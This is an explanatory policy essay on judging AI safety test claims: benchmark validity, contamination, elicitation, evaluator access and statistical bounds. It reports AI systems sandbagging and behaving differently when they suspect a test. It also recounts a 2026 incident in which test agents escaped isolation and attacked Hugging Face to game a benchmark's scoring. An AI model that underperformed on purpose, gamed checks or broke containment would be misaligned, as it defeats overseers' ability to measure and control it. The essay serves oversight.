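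Of the 445 benchmarks, 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% included evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the coding involved judgement, and pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without formal peer review. These are the tests a regulator is most likely to receive, and there is little reason to expect them to be better than the ones reviewed.

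In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks ranked them similarly. Refusal benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero with one another, so a model's rank on one was a poor guide to its rank on another. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement need not mean the tests are bad, since "refusal" may cover several different things. But a buyer who reads that a model "scores well on refusal" cannot tell which of those things the company measured.

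They also found that accuracy scores on BBQ, a widely used bias test, correlate more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question describes Maria and John going to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so some apparent progress on bias may just be progress in reasoning.

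Agreement also depends on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, with a correlation of 0.84, but the correlation for privacy was 0.29. For malware, the category closest to the claim about M, it was 0.78, but a benchmark's malware rankings agreed slightly better with its own rankings for other harms than with another benchmark's malware rankings. They therefore recommend using at least two benchmarks for claims about malware. They tested 13 small, open models, so the figures may differ for a model like M, but asking for a second test takes little effort.

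Benchmarks can also agree with one another and still miss the same risks. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers had already defined, and only 34% state which risks they leave out. For 79%, the main result is a pass or fail rate, so a vague hint and working ransomware would count the same.

### When the test is in the training data

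Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory. Bean and colleagues point out that this is likely even when developers act in good faith, because popular tests spread across the internet and companies train on much of it.

Gekker and colleagues describe a test in which a model has to find a security flaw in code. If the solution was in the training data, the test measures recall. If the model has internet access, it may look the flaw up, and the test then measures search. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

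The usual sign of contamination is a lower score on newly written questions of the same kind. This happened with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Designers can also put a unique string of characters, known as a canary, in the test files. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen the files. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the company that runs the model may keep whatever testers send to its servers.

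Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is in a capability test and safer than it is in a safeguard test, and the second error worries a regulator more. If the company used the 500 requests, or paraphrases of them, to train M to refuse, the 0.4% shows only that the training worked on those requests. An official could have outside experts write 500 new requests to the same specification without seeing the originals. If M then gives usable help with 5% of them, the new requests might be harder to refuse, so the testers should also send both sets to an older model that was trained on neither. If the older model gives usable help equally often on both sets, contamination is the likelier explanation for the difference in M's results.

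### A trial that disagreed with the benchmarks

By 2025 AI models were doing very well on biology benchmarks. On one test of practical virology, the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) then found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. A regulator might reasonably conclude from this evidence that AI turns a novice into something like an expert.

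Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried the same comparison in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet with AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to work on five tasks, from using a pipette to growing cells and producing a virus. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave participants a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

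The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but this difference was not statistically significant either. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis, which the researchers planned only after seeing the results, estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

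Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. Benchmarks use precise questions written by experts, while novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences for one task. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities even in computer-based tasks.

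Both results can be right, because the benchmarks test knowledge and the trial tested whether people could use that knowledge to complete laboratory tasks. The trial is the closer measure of whether novices could make a dangerous virus, but it doesn't show that AI gives no help. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

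The models are now the biggest limitation. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which far stronger ones have since replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and an official in December 2026 should not use it to clear a current model. The design is still worth copying, because a similar trial for M would show whether "usable" answers help a novice get into a practice network, which counting refusals cannot show.

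### What a finding covers and when it expires

The evaluation boundary is the exact version, configuration, uses and conditions to which a finding applies. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the record also state who uses the system, which outside tools and data it relies on, which decisions people make themselves, and what the evaluators left out. For the claim about M, the boundary might be written as: "Version 3, through the public chat service, with the filters in place on 3 November 2026; single requests in English; no web access and no ability to run code."

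Written out like this, the claim is much narrower than "M is safe." The 0.4% figure does not apply to requests in Portuguese or to long conversations in which the user builds up an attack piece by piece. The official can then decide whether those gaps matter.

The finding is no longer valid for a new version of M, or for the same version with new tools. If the company lets M run code, M can test an attack and fix it when it fails, so an answer that used to be useless may become usable. The finding also stops being valid when M is put to a new use. If a hospital lets M act on emails and patient records, an outsider may be able to misuse M by hiding instructions in an email, which the 500 requests didn't test. Kalkar and colleagues also would not automatically apply a finding to a different group of users or another jurisdiction.

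Applying this literally could be unworkable, since a company may adjust its filters every week. How strictly a regulator applies it should depend on how easily the test can be repeated. A company can rerun 500 automated requests after every change, so a regulator can suspend the finding until it does. Nobody can repeat an eight-week laboratory trial that often, so a regulator will have to judge whether a change is large enough to affect the finding. A new use needs more than a rerun, because the harm, the actor and the path may all be different. The finding should also have an expiry date, since attackers learn new methods even if M never changes.

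### Which risks to test for

People who agree on all of this still disagree about which risks to test for. The Illinois audit law and both federal proposals for IVOs focus on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues object that this puts developers' priorities first. They want outside evaluators to also cover everyday harms in deployed systems, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants.

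The main reason for testing only for catastrophe is that society cannot wait for a disaster and then learn from it. By contrast, victims of a biased hiring tool can complain, courts can examine the records, and existing regulators already deal with discrimination and unsafe products. Few people are qualified to test frontier models, and testing hiring software would take their time away from testing for biological weapons risks. Some of the evidence above also favours narrow tests. Benchmarks agree reasonably well on concrete harms but poorly on privacy and hate, so a law that required benchmark scores for everything would produce many uninformative scores.

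Advocates of a broader scope point to the organisations that need the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know how a system will affect their own staff and customers, which a bioweapons test does not measure. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that benchmarks measure only a system's immediate output, and that field tests and longer studies are needed to measure what happens when people act on it. On this view, the poor agreement on privacy is a reason to change the tests rather than stop testing.

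The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kalkar and colleagues accept that not every AI tool needs an outside evaluator and that existing sector rules are sometimes enough. The main disagreement is over whether anyone else will check for everyday harms if the new evaluators don't. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a 2025 White House budget office memo that requires US government agencies to test high-impact AI under realistic conditions before using it and to monitor it afterwards. Private buyers often have no such duty and may not even have the right to test. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that nearly signed a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of an AI product. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, but a small clinic buying M might not have noticed it.

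It therefore seems reasonable to require outside testing of models only for severe harms while evaluators are scarce, provided that the law also lets buyers test what they use. Legislators could ban contract terms like the one the law school was offered and require developers to give buyers the technical information they need. The EU's AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to share such information with companies that build those models into their own products.

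## Checking that the test could have revealed a dangerous ability

A test can measure the right thing and still miss a dangerous ability because the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Suppose an official asks what M could do for a thief who removed its safeguards, and the company answers that it "found no dangerous cyber ability". That answer is very weak evidence if two engineers spent an afternoon looking. It is much stronger if ten specialists spent a month looking with good tools, although all ten may have missed something.

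Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. An honest score on a capability test shows the least M can do, and M may be able to do more with clearer instructions, better tools or another try. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is and its safeguards look stronger than they are. The company sent each request only once, so its 0.4% figure applies to attackers who give up after one refusal.

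### What a thorough search looks like

To measure a dangerous ability, testers need a version of M that does not refuse, which evaluators call a "helpful-only" model, and they need the filters around it turned off. A refusal from the released version gets the same score as a failure, so zero successes could mean that M cannot write attack code or only that it declined to. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who can test only the commercial product cannot measure ability reliably, because its safeguards hide what the model can do.

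Tools matter almost as much. Testers usually connect a model to software that lets it run commands, keep notes and correct its own mistakes, and this software can significantly change the same model's score. M's testers should give it tools at least as good as those a competent criminal could put together.

Testers can easily make too few attempts, but the number is easy to check. If M has a 2% chance of completing a practice break-in on each independent attempt, a tester who tries once will miss the ability 98% of the time. Fifty attempts would reveal it about 64% of the time, and 200 attempts about 98%. A thief with a copy of M could keep trying for as long as they had computers to run it. The amount of computation per attempt matters for the same reason, so the company should report both.

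An official should also ask how many hours experts spent on the test, because "a two-week evaluation" doesn't specify how much work was done. Five people put in about 200 hours over five working days and about 800 over 20. Hours from people who break into networks for a living count for more here than hours from general software engineers.

A company can check its whole test set-up at once by running a model whose score is already known. ExploitGym, for example, is a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. Willison (2026) quotes its May 2026 results in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while every other combination of model and software solved fewer than 15. Suppose M's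 maker reports 12. The score could be low because M is weak or because the testers' set-up is. The company can find out by running GPT-5.5 in the same set-up. If GPT-5.5 solves only 40 tasks there, the set-up is understating ability, and M's 12 is probably too low as well.

The best known result goes out of date quickly, though. Before an incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models had together produced correct answers to 700 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This combined total is not comparable with a single model's score, and some of the answers may have come from cheating. Still, a regulator who took 157 as the maximum in May would have been badly wrong within two months.

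### Models that hold back or notice the test

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, by the model or by those who prepare it. A company that wanted M to stay below a threshold could train it to fail cyber exercises or give it poor tools. A model can also sandbag without anyone intending it to. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI systems, lists strategic underperformance among the behaviours of older models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate of sandbagging is hard to measure because a tester would have to know how much ability the model held back.

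Rates are easier to find for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave the same, but it may also behave better than it would in use. In 2025 Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. A year later Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its published report on testing the model, that the model's stated awareness of being tested was "significantly higher than in prior models". Models from OpenAI and Meta have also speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested.

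What a model writes is only part of the picture. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of that system card, gives the results for individual turns in the test conversations:

| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Internal activity only | 6.5% |
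| Written text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Reading only the text would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns, while the two methods together found it in 7.6%. Internal signs of awareness appeared in about 29% of conversations. A company could truthfully publish any of these three figures for the same model, so an official needs to know which method produced a reported rate and whether it counts turns or conversations.

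Outsiders often cannot measure even the test awareness that a model expresses in its written reasoning. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found suspicion of a test in 19% of single-step episodes and 6% of longer ones in which the model acted and then saw the results. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. OpenAI's models returned their reasoning too rarely for a firm conclusion. Claude Fable 5.2 supplied only summaries, and the lack of any sign of awareness in them is weak evidence that the model was unaware.

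How much test awareness distorts a result depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If a model with those rates suspected a test a fifth of the time, the overall figure would be 36%, close to 39%. If it suspected a test nine times in ten, the figure would be about 26% and would seriously understate the danger. This arithmetic assumes that the two groups of episodes were otherwise alike, but the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked the most like tests.

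An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI gives more direct evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and observed what it did next. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness of being tested can therefore nearly halve a measured rate, but an official should not use these numbers to correct M's results, since they come from one older model and one kind of misbehaviour.

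Awareness of being tested can also make a model more compliant. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour, then decided that the test probably required it to do the task, and did it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a single awareness rate obscures differences between kinds of awareness that have different effects, and it links compliance to cases where a model treats the test as one of capabilities. A model that thinks M's 500 requests are a test of skill might therefore help more than it would if a criminal made them. Evaluators should report how often the model noticed it was being tested and what kind of test it thought it was in.

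Evaluators have three main responses. They can make tests more realistic, and the lower rate in *SayDo*'s longer episodes suggests that this may help. They can read the model's reasoning, which catches only what the model writes down. Or they can examine its internal activity and suppress the signs of awareness to see whether behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. For a safeguard or behaviour test, a regulator should ask for the results with and without awareness. If the company has only the result with awareness, the regulator should treat it as a favourable estimate.

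### Levels of access and time to use them

An outside evaluator can do this only if the company gives it enough access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | The evaluator can | The company discloses | Time | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question the model before release, including versions without refusals; read its raw reasoning; switch filters on and off | Standing instructions, tools, safeguards and their measured performance, and statements about its own test results | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and a basic minimum for the model's ability |
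| 2 | Retrain the model on the evaluator's own data; see the probabilities behind its answers and the filters' responses | How it ran its own tests, and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | A closer estimate of full ability, and where the filters are weak |
| 3 | Examine and change the model's internal activity; retrain it more freely; test the filters separately | Full test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Hidden abilities, possible sandbagging, and whether the company's reported results hold up |

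For M, level 1 would be enough to distinguish a refusal from an inability. Level 2 would show whether a little retraining brings out an ability that ordinary questions miss. The probabilities also let an evaluator estimate how likely an answer is without asking the question thousands of times. Only level 3 would let an outsider look for unspoken awareness.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They suggest level 1 for minor updates, level 2 for significant jumps in capability, and level 3 when a release decision depends on the result. The Code can be read in other ways. They acknowledge that they worked from public information, so they may not have known about all the access some evaluators had.

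Apollo Research would go further, giving evaluators access to internal activity by default wherever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or awareness of being tested, even if the model rarely voices either. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had already argued that questioning a model from outside is not enough. But Apollo is an evaluator and naturally favors more access, and as of January no outsider had tried level 3 methods on a closed model, so most evidence of their value comes from open ones. A sensible rule would be to require level 2 for any new frontier model, and level 3 where the company's claim is about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

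Evaluators have often had far less time than the table assumes. The UK AI Security Institute (the British government's testing body) and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun those that fail. Evaluators with only five days can make little use of extra documents.

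A longer period causes delay, and the company may change the model while the evaluators are working. The evaluators could spend most of the 20 days on a near-final version of M and then repeat a sample of the tests on version 3 itself.

### The test that escaped

Thorough elicitation is itself dangerous, because a tester who removes a model's refusals, gives it tools and lets it work for days has created much of the danger the test is meant to warn about. In July 2026, several OpenAI models in such a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

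OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that protect its public products because it wanted to know the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they found ways around both limits.

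*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents' messages and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of these findings, and the company restarted its cyber tests. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, then disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its models the next day.

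The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI first said they were trying to get the benchmark's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later found that the agents could already produce the answers and were trying to learn how the scoring software worked so they could get it to accept answers they had not earned. OpenAI then disclosed that its version of the software never made the check the agents were trying to get past. The attack did not improve their scores.

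Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests, and a Meta model reportedly compromised another company in August. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after such incidents. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security controls alone will fix this.

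A standard that demands thorough elicitation therefore has to cover containment as well, and it should bind outside evaluators and government testers as much as companies. The failures at OpenAI suggest some minimum terms:

- Someone outside the test team tries to break the isolation before the test starts.
- Monitoring covers what the agents do and what they write to one another while the test is running, and the people on duty can stop it at once.
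- One named person receives every warning sign, so that a report from May reaches whoever is deciding in July whether to resume.
- The model has a way to give up. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.
- The tester keeps the logs and promptly notifies the regulator and anyone affected.

Containment also affects the score, because a model that escapes the test environment can look up answers or change its own records. If M's maker reports a high score, the official should ask how the company ruled out cheating.

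Tests just before release would have missed all of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development. Laws that impose duties when a model is released have the same gap. California's SB 53 partly fills it by requiring developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

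### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment can show an evaluator whether a company monitors its own AI agents properly and what its staff do when an alarm goes off. Even level 3 access would not show this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for arrangements that give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat producers.

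METR did the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts and spoke to staff, but could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

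In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged similar access on 12 September, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. More than 100 people then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose their methods, their findings and the access they were given. The letter also sets conditions on ownership and payment, which matter because companies may pay their assessors.

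Contracts can provide less than pledges of this kind promise. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement does not give them the employee-level access Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. An official who hears that a company "has embedded evaluators" should ask to see the terms.

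Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They would start with how the company monitors its internal agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development. That seems right for the largest developers, but few outside organisations can make rigorous and secure assessments, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A legislator who requires continuous assessment at every developer next year may therefore get only the appearance of it.

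### Companies' security concerns

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. The probabilities that level 2 reveals can help someone work out a model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan an attack. An evaluator who assesses several developers might accidentally carry one company's methods to another. If access is remote, a hacker who steals an evaluator's password could also get in.

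Arrangements that other industries use for similar problems would address most of these concerns. The model can stay on the company's servers while evaluators work through a controlled connection. The company can limit their accounts to what they need, record what they do and end their access on an agreed date. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work on company laptops in a locked room. European Central Bank inspectors get a secure office at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its relevant systems. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and AI evaluators could accept a similar delay before joining a competitor of the company they evaluated. Secure hardware may eventually allow deeper tests without exposing the model.

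Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues conclude that level 2 is feasible for frontier companies today. Security concerns weigh most against giving outsiders access to a model's internals and least against giving them more time, because another fortnight with the same controlled connection exposes little that the first week did not.

AI companies might also fear embarrassment and lawsuits. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and the same could happen to an AI company's assessment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that companies will have to bear much of this risk, since the assessment is meant to find problems. They suggest letting companies redact sensitive details and publish a reply. They also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. Regulators should be wary of these clauses, because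 a company could use one to suppress an important finding. At the least, the company should have to announce that it withdrew.

As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that its more secretive competitors avoid. That is a good argument for requiring every large developer to undergo these assessments once there are enough evaluators.

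### Whether access is evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a strong objection to this enthusiasm in its title. An evaluator can spend months at a company and learn nothing that a regulator can use. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) similarly asks whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight.

The inquiry at OpenAI partly supports this. OpenAI asked the evaluators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they could not determine why the company missed the signs in May. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Readers who knew only that two respected organisations had worked on site could easily have assumed that those organisations had examined everything.

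But in those same six days, the evaluators explained the attack better than OpenAI's first statement had, and they could not have done so without access to the agents' reasoning. METR's discovery at Anthropic also depended on inside knowledge. Some findings therefore require access, even though access alone proves nothing. Asking evaluators for more detail is a better response to the objection than giving them less access.

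An evaluator's access produces evidence when the evaluator records how it used that access. For example, a regulator can use a report that two experts gave version 3, without refusals, 200 attempts at each of 40 practice break-ins, and that it completed three of them. That the experts spent three months at the company is not a finding about M. The regulator can also use the fact that the company refused to hand over the records of its own 500 requests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that a company explain any such refusal to the evaluator. The evaluator should publish the explanation with the result so that the regulator can decide whether to demand the records.

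## Reading the numbers: sample size, error and thresholds

Even if the company tested the right thing and tried hard enough, its figure of 0.4% could be too low by chance. M answered 500 requests out of the millions it may receive, and another 500 might have produced a different rate. The official therefore needs to know how high M's true rate could be, given the company's result.

### How high the true rate could be

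Factories face the same problem when they inspect a sample of parts. *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, in NIST's statistics handbook, covers the factory version. For M, a "defective part" is a usable answer to a cyberattack request, which means the safeguards failed.

Suppose the company had sent only 300 requests and seen no failures. If M's true failure rate were 1%, it would handle each request safely with probability 0.99, and all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 22%. That result would therefore be unsurprising at a rate of 0.5% but unlikely at 1% or more.

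The 95% upper bound is the true rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. For n requests and no failures, take the nth root of 0.05 and subtract it from 1:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 requests, the formula gives 0.99%, which is just low enough to support a claim of "fewer than 1%"; 298 requests would not be enough. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives nearly the same answer and is easier to calculate. Stricter limits need far more requests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to false alerts from software that detects AI-written text, and calculates that showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without a false alert.

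When there are some failures, the bound has no short formula, but in Excel, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives the upper bound for k failures in n requests. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) derives this "exact" bound, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934.

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Is "fewer than 1%" shown? |
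|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0.99% | Just |
| 3 of 300 | 1% | 2.6% | No |
| 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 1.25% | No |
| 4 of 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.91% | Yes |

The company's own result, in the third row, is encouraging but does not establish the claim. If M's true failure rate were exactly 1%, 500 requests would still produce two or fewer failures about 12% of the time.

With 500 requests, zero or one failure shows at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and ten or more show that it is above 1%. Two to nine failures establish neither. A standard has to specify how to treat such a result, because a company will naturally read "not shown to exceed the limit" as "within the limit".

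If many evaluators ran independent tests of this kind and each calculated a 95% upper bound, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate. The 95% describes the method, though people often take it to mean that there is a 95% chance the true rate lies below a particular bound.

The confidence level and the method also change the bound. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses 90% confidence, so it lists a bound of 0.8% for no failures in 300. At 99% the bound would be 1.5%, and the claim would fail. The Wilson method, an approximation described in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, gives 0.89% at 95%. A standard should fix both the confidence level and the method so that the company cannot pick the most favourable ones afterwards.

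The closer the observed failure rate is to the limit, the more requests a company needs to test. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of AI control systems, found that this number grows rapidly. If M kept failing on 0.8% of requests, the company would need to test about 7,000 requests to show that the true rate is below 1%.

### Ten wordings of one request

The bound also assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose the company's clean run of 300 used 30 attack scenarios, each worded ten ways. If M refuses one wording of a scenario, it will probably refuse the others too, so ten such answers carry less information than ten answers about unrelated attacks.

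Statisticians allow for this with a correlation between answers in the same group. Zero means that the answers in a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 means that all ten always come out the same. The correlation gives a "design effect", the factor by which the sample is worth less than it appears:

design effect = 1 + (requests per group − 1) × correlation

With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Dividing 300 by 5.5 gives an effective sample of about 55. No failures in 55 independent requests gives an upper bound of about 5.3%, so the same failure-free run no longer comes close to supporting the claim.

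A clean run can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every answer is the same. The company could estimate it from an older model that fails more often. Without an estimate, a cautious official can count only the scenarios, which gives a bound of 9.5%. Even a correlation of 0.1 would put the bound at 1.9%.

Rewording is still worthwhile because real attackers do it. But for the same number of requests, testing 300 different scenarios would show much more about the whole class than testing 30 scenarios in ten wordings each. Anthropic recommends calculating errors on the unit the evaluator sampled, such as the passage in a reading test with several questions per passage. For M, that unit is the scenario. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that shared authorship, a less obvious kind of grouping, can also break the assumption of independence, which could happen if one engineer wrote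 all 500 requests.

All of this matters only if the official wants to know about requests outside the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the exact questions in the test. "Generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider set of similar questions, and its error bars are wider because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. The company's claim is about a class of requests, so the wider error bars apply. A buyer comparing M with a rival should remember that two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on the wider set.

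### When the scoring software misses failures

Software that scores the answers will make some mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of real failures and never flags a harmless answer. The official should then divide the bound by 0.8. For the clean run of 300, that raises the bound from 0.99% to about 1.24%, so the run no longer supports the claim.

Software also raises false alarms. The share of real failures it catches is its sensitivity, and the share of harmless answers it correctly passes is its specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how they combine. If M's true rate were 2%, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the software would flag 0.8 × 2% of answers correctly and 1% × 98% wrongly, for a reported rate of 2.58%. Working backwards gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

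true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Entering 2.58% into the formula returns the true rate of 2%. But at very low rates the correction can give impossible results. With the same software and the company's reported 0.4%, it gives a true rate of minus 0.76%. Software with that specificity should have produced about five false alarms in 500 answers, but it flagged only two answers in total, so either the specificity estimate was wrong or the company was lucky.

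False alarms are easy to check for, since experts need to read only the two flagged answers. Missed failures are harder. If experts read 100 of the 498 unflagged answers and find no failures, they still cannot rule out 13 missed failures in the whole set, which with the two known ones would make a rate of 3%. A more efficient check is to give the software 100 answers already known to be usable, perhaps from a version of M without refusals, and count how many it catches. If it catches 80, its true sensitivity could be as low as 72%, and the bound for the clean run should rise to about 1.4%.

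*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that errors in the measured sensitivity or specificity have more effect as the formula's denominator shrinks. The same error would distort the result four times as much with a denominator of 0.2 as with one of 0.8. The paper also warns that the software may make different mistakes on different models, so a sensitivity measured on version 2 of M may not hold for version 3. Researchers routinely skip the correction and treat the software's raw scores as the truth.

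### When attackers keep trying

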